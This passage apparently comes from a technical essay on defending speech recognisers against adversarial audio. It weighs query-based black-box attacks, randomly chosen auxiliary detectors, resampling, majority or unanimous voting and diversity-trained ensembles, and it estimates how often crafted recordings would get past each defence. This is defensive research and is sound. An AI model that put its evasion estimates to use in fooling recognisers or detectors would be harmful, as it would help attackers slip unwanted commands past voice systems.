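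Secrecy protects a recogniser even less if the attacker can query it. Chen, Yuan and colleagues needed only about 1,500 queries to imitate a service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) presents Occam, an attack that needs only a service's final output, so hiding confidence scores doesn't stop it. Fang and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for Occam using roughly 10,000 queries, but Guo and colleagues could not check its results because neither the code nor the recordings were public.

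An attacker can learn much less from an auxiliary recogniser in a detector than from a public service. The user never needs to see the recogniser's transcript, so the attacker learns only whether the detector raised an alarm. A long series of nearly identical recordings would also look suspicious. But attacks that don't need queries avoid both obstacles, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such attacks can work on services whose designs are secret.

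The defender could also choose auxiliaries at random but, as with randomly chosen number formats, an attacker who can keep trying will soon succeed. Suppose the detector picks one of ten auxiliaries for each check, and an attacker's recording fools the target and three of the ten. In five independent attempts, the recording would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Random choice takes less computation than running all ten auxiliaries but is less secure, since running all ten would expose this recording every time.

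Replacing recognisers regularly may be more useful, because an attacker can't be sure a recording that worked last month will still work. For example, recordings that had fooled Siri stopped working in 2019, although the researchers did not establish what had changed.

Processing the audio before recognition can have a similar effect. When Guo and colleagues reduced the sampling rate to between 5,200 and 6,000 samples per second, at most 2 of 20 recordings still worked on any service. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted recordings held up better, still causing a word error rate of 56 per cent on VibeVoice-ASR after resampling. Reducing the sampling rate may therefore block an attacker's chosen command without making the recogniser transcribe the original sentence correctly.

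### Voting on the transcript

When three recognisers vote, an attacker has to fool only two. In the toy model with perpendicular gradients, this requires a perturbation 3 dB louder than fooling one does. To get past a detector that raises an alarm at any disagreement, the attacker has to fool all three, which requires a perturbation 4.8 dB louder than fooling one.

Guo and colleagues' random version succeeded 70, 60 and 75 per cent of the time on the three services. If those successes were independent, a recording would fool at least two services 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it fooled the most vulnerable one, so majority voting would not help. It would fool all three about 32 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimity would help.

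Voting doesn't look much better against attacks that only cause errors. On the single English speaker, Zhang and colleagues' attack gave Qwen3-ASR, FireRed-ASR and Fun-ASR word error rates of 27, 34 and 44 per cent. Each rate is a rough estimate of the chance that any given word is wrong. Two or more recognisers would be wrong on about 28 per cent of the words if the errors were independent, and on up to 34 per cent if the recognisers tended to fail on the same words. A majority vote would not beat Qwen3-ASR alone in either case.

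### Training recognisers to differ

A defender could train a group of recognisers to have dissimilar gradients, instead of hoping that separately built ones have different weaknesses. In the toy model, reducing the cosine between four recognisers' gradients from 0.5 to zero would force the attacker to make the joint perturbation 4 dB louder. With negative cosines, it would have to be louder still. But training can't make the gradients oppose each other in every direction, because all the recognisers still have to output a command when someone says it clearly.

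In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), Kariyappa and Qureshi penalised aligned gradients while training groups of image classifiers, and found that the groups resisted transferred attacks better. Yang, Li and colleagues later argued in *TRS* (2021) that dissimilar gradients prevent transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change abruptly as the input changes. The toy model avoids this problem by assuming linear recognisers.

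Reported gains can also depend on weak tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 published defences they re-examined by adapting their attacks to each one. One defence was a group of image classifiers trained to make diverse predictions, a related method that does not directly penalise aligned gradients. A fair test for speech would therefore have to attack all the recognisers together and measure how much louder the perturbation must be than when the same recognisers are trained in the ordinary way.

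Even making the recognisers' gradients perpendicular might help less than making each recogniser more robust. To fool four recognisers with perpendicular gradients, the toy attacker needs a perturbation 6 dB louder than it needs to fool one. Doubling the threshold m of a single recogniser has the same effect, without the need to run three others.
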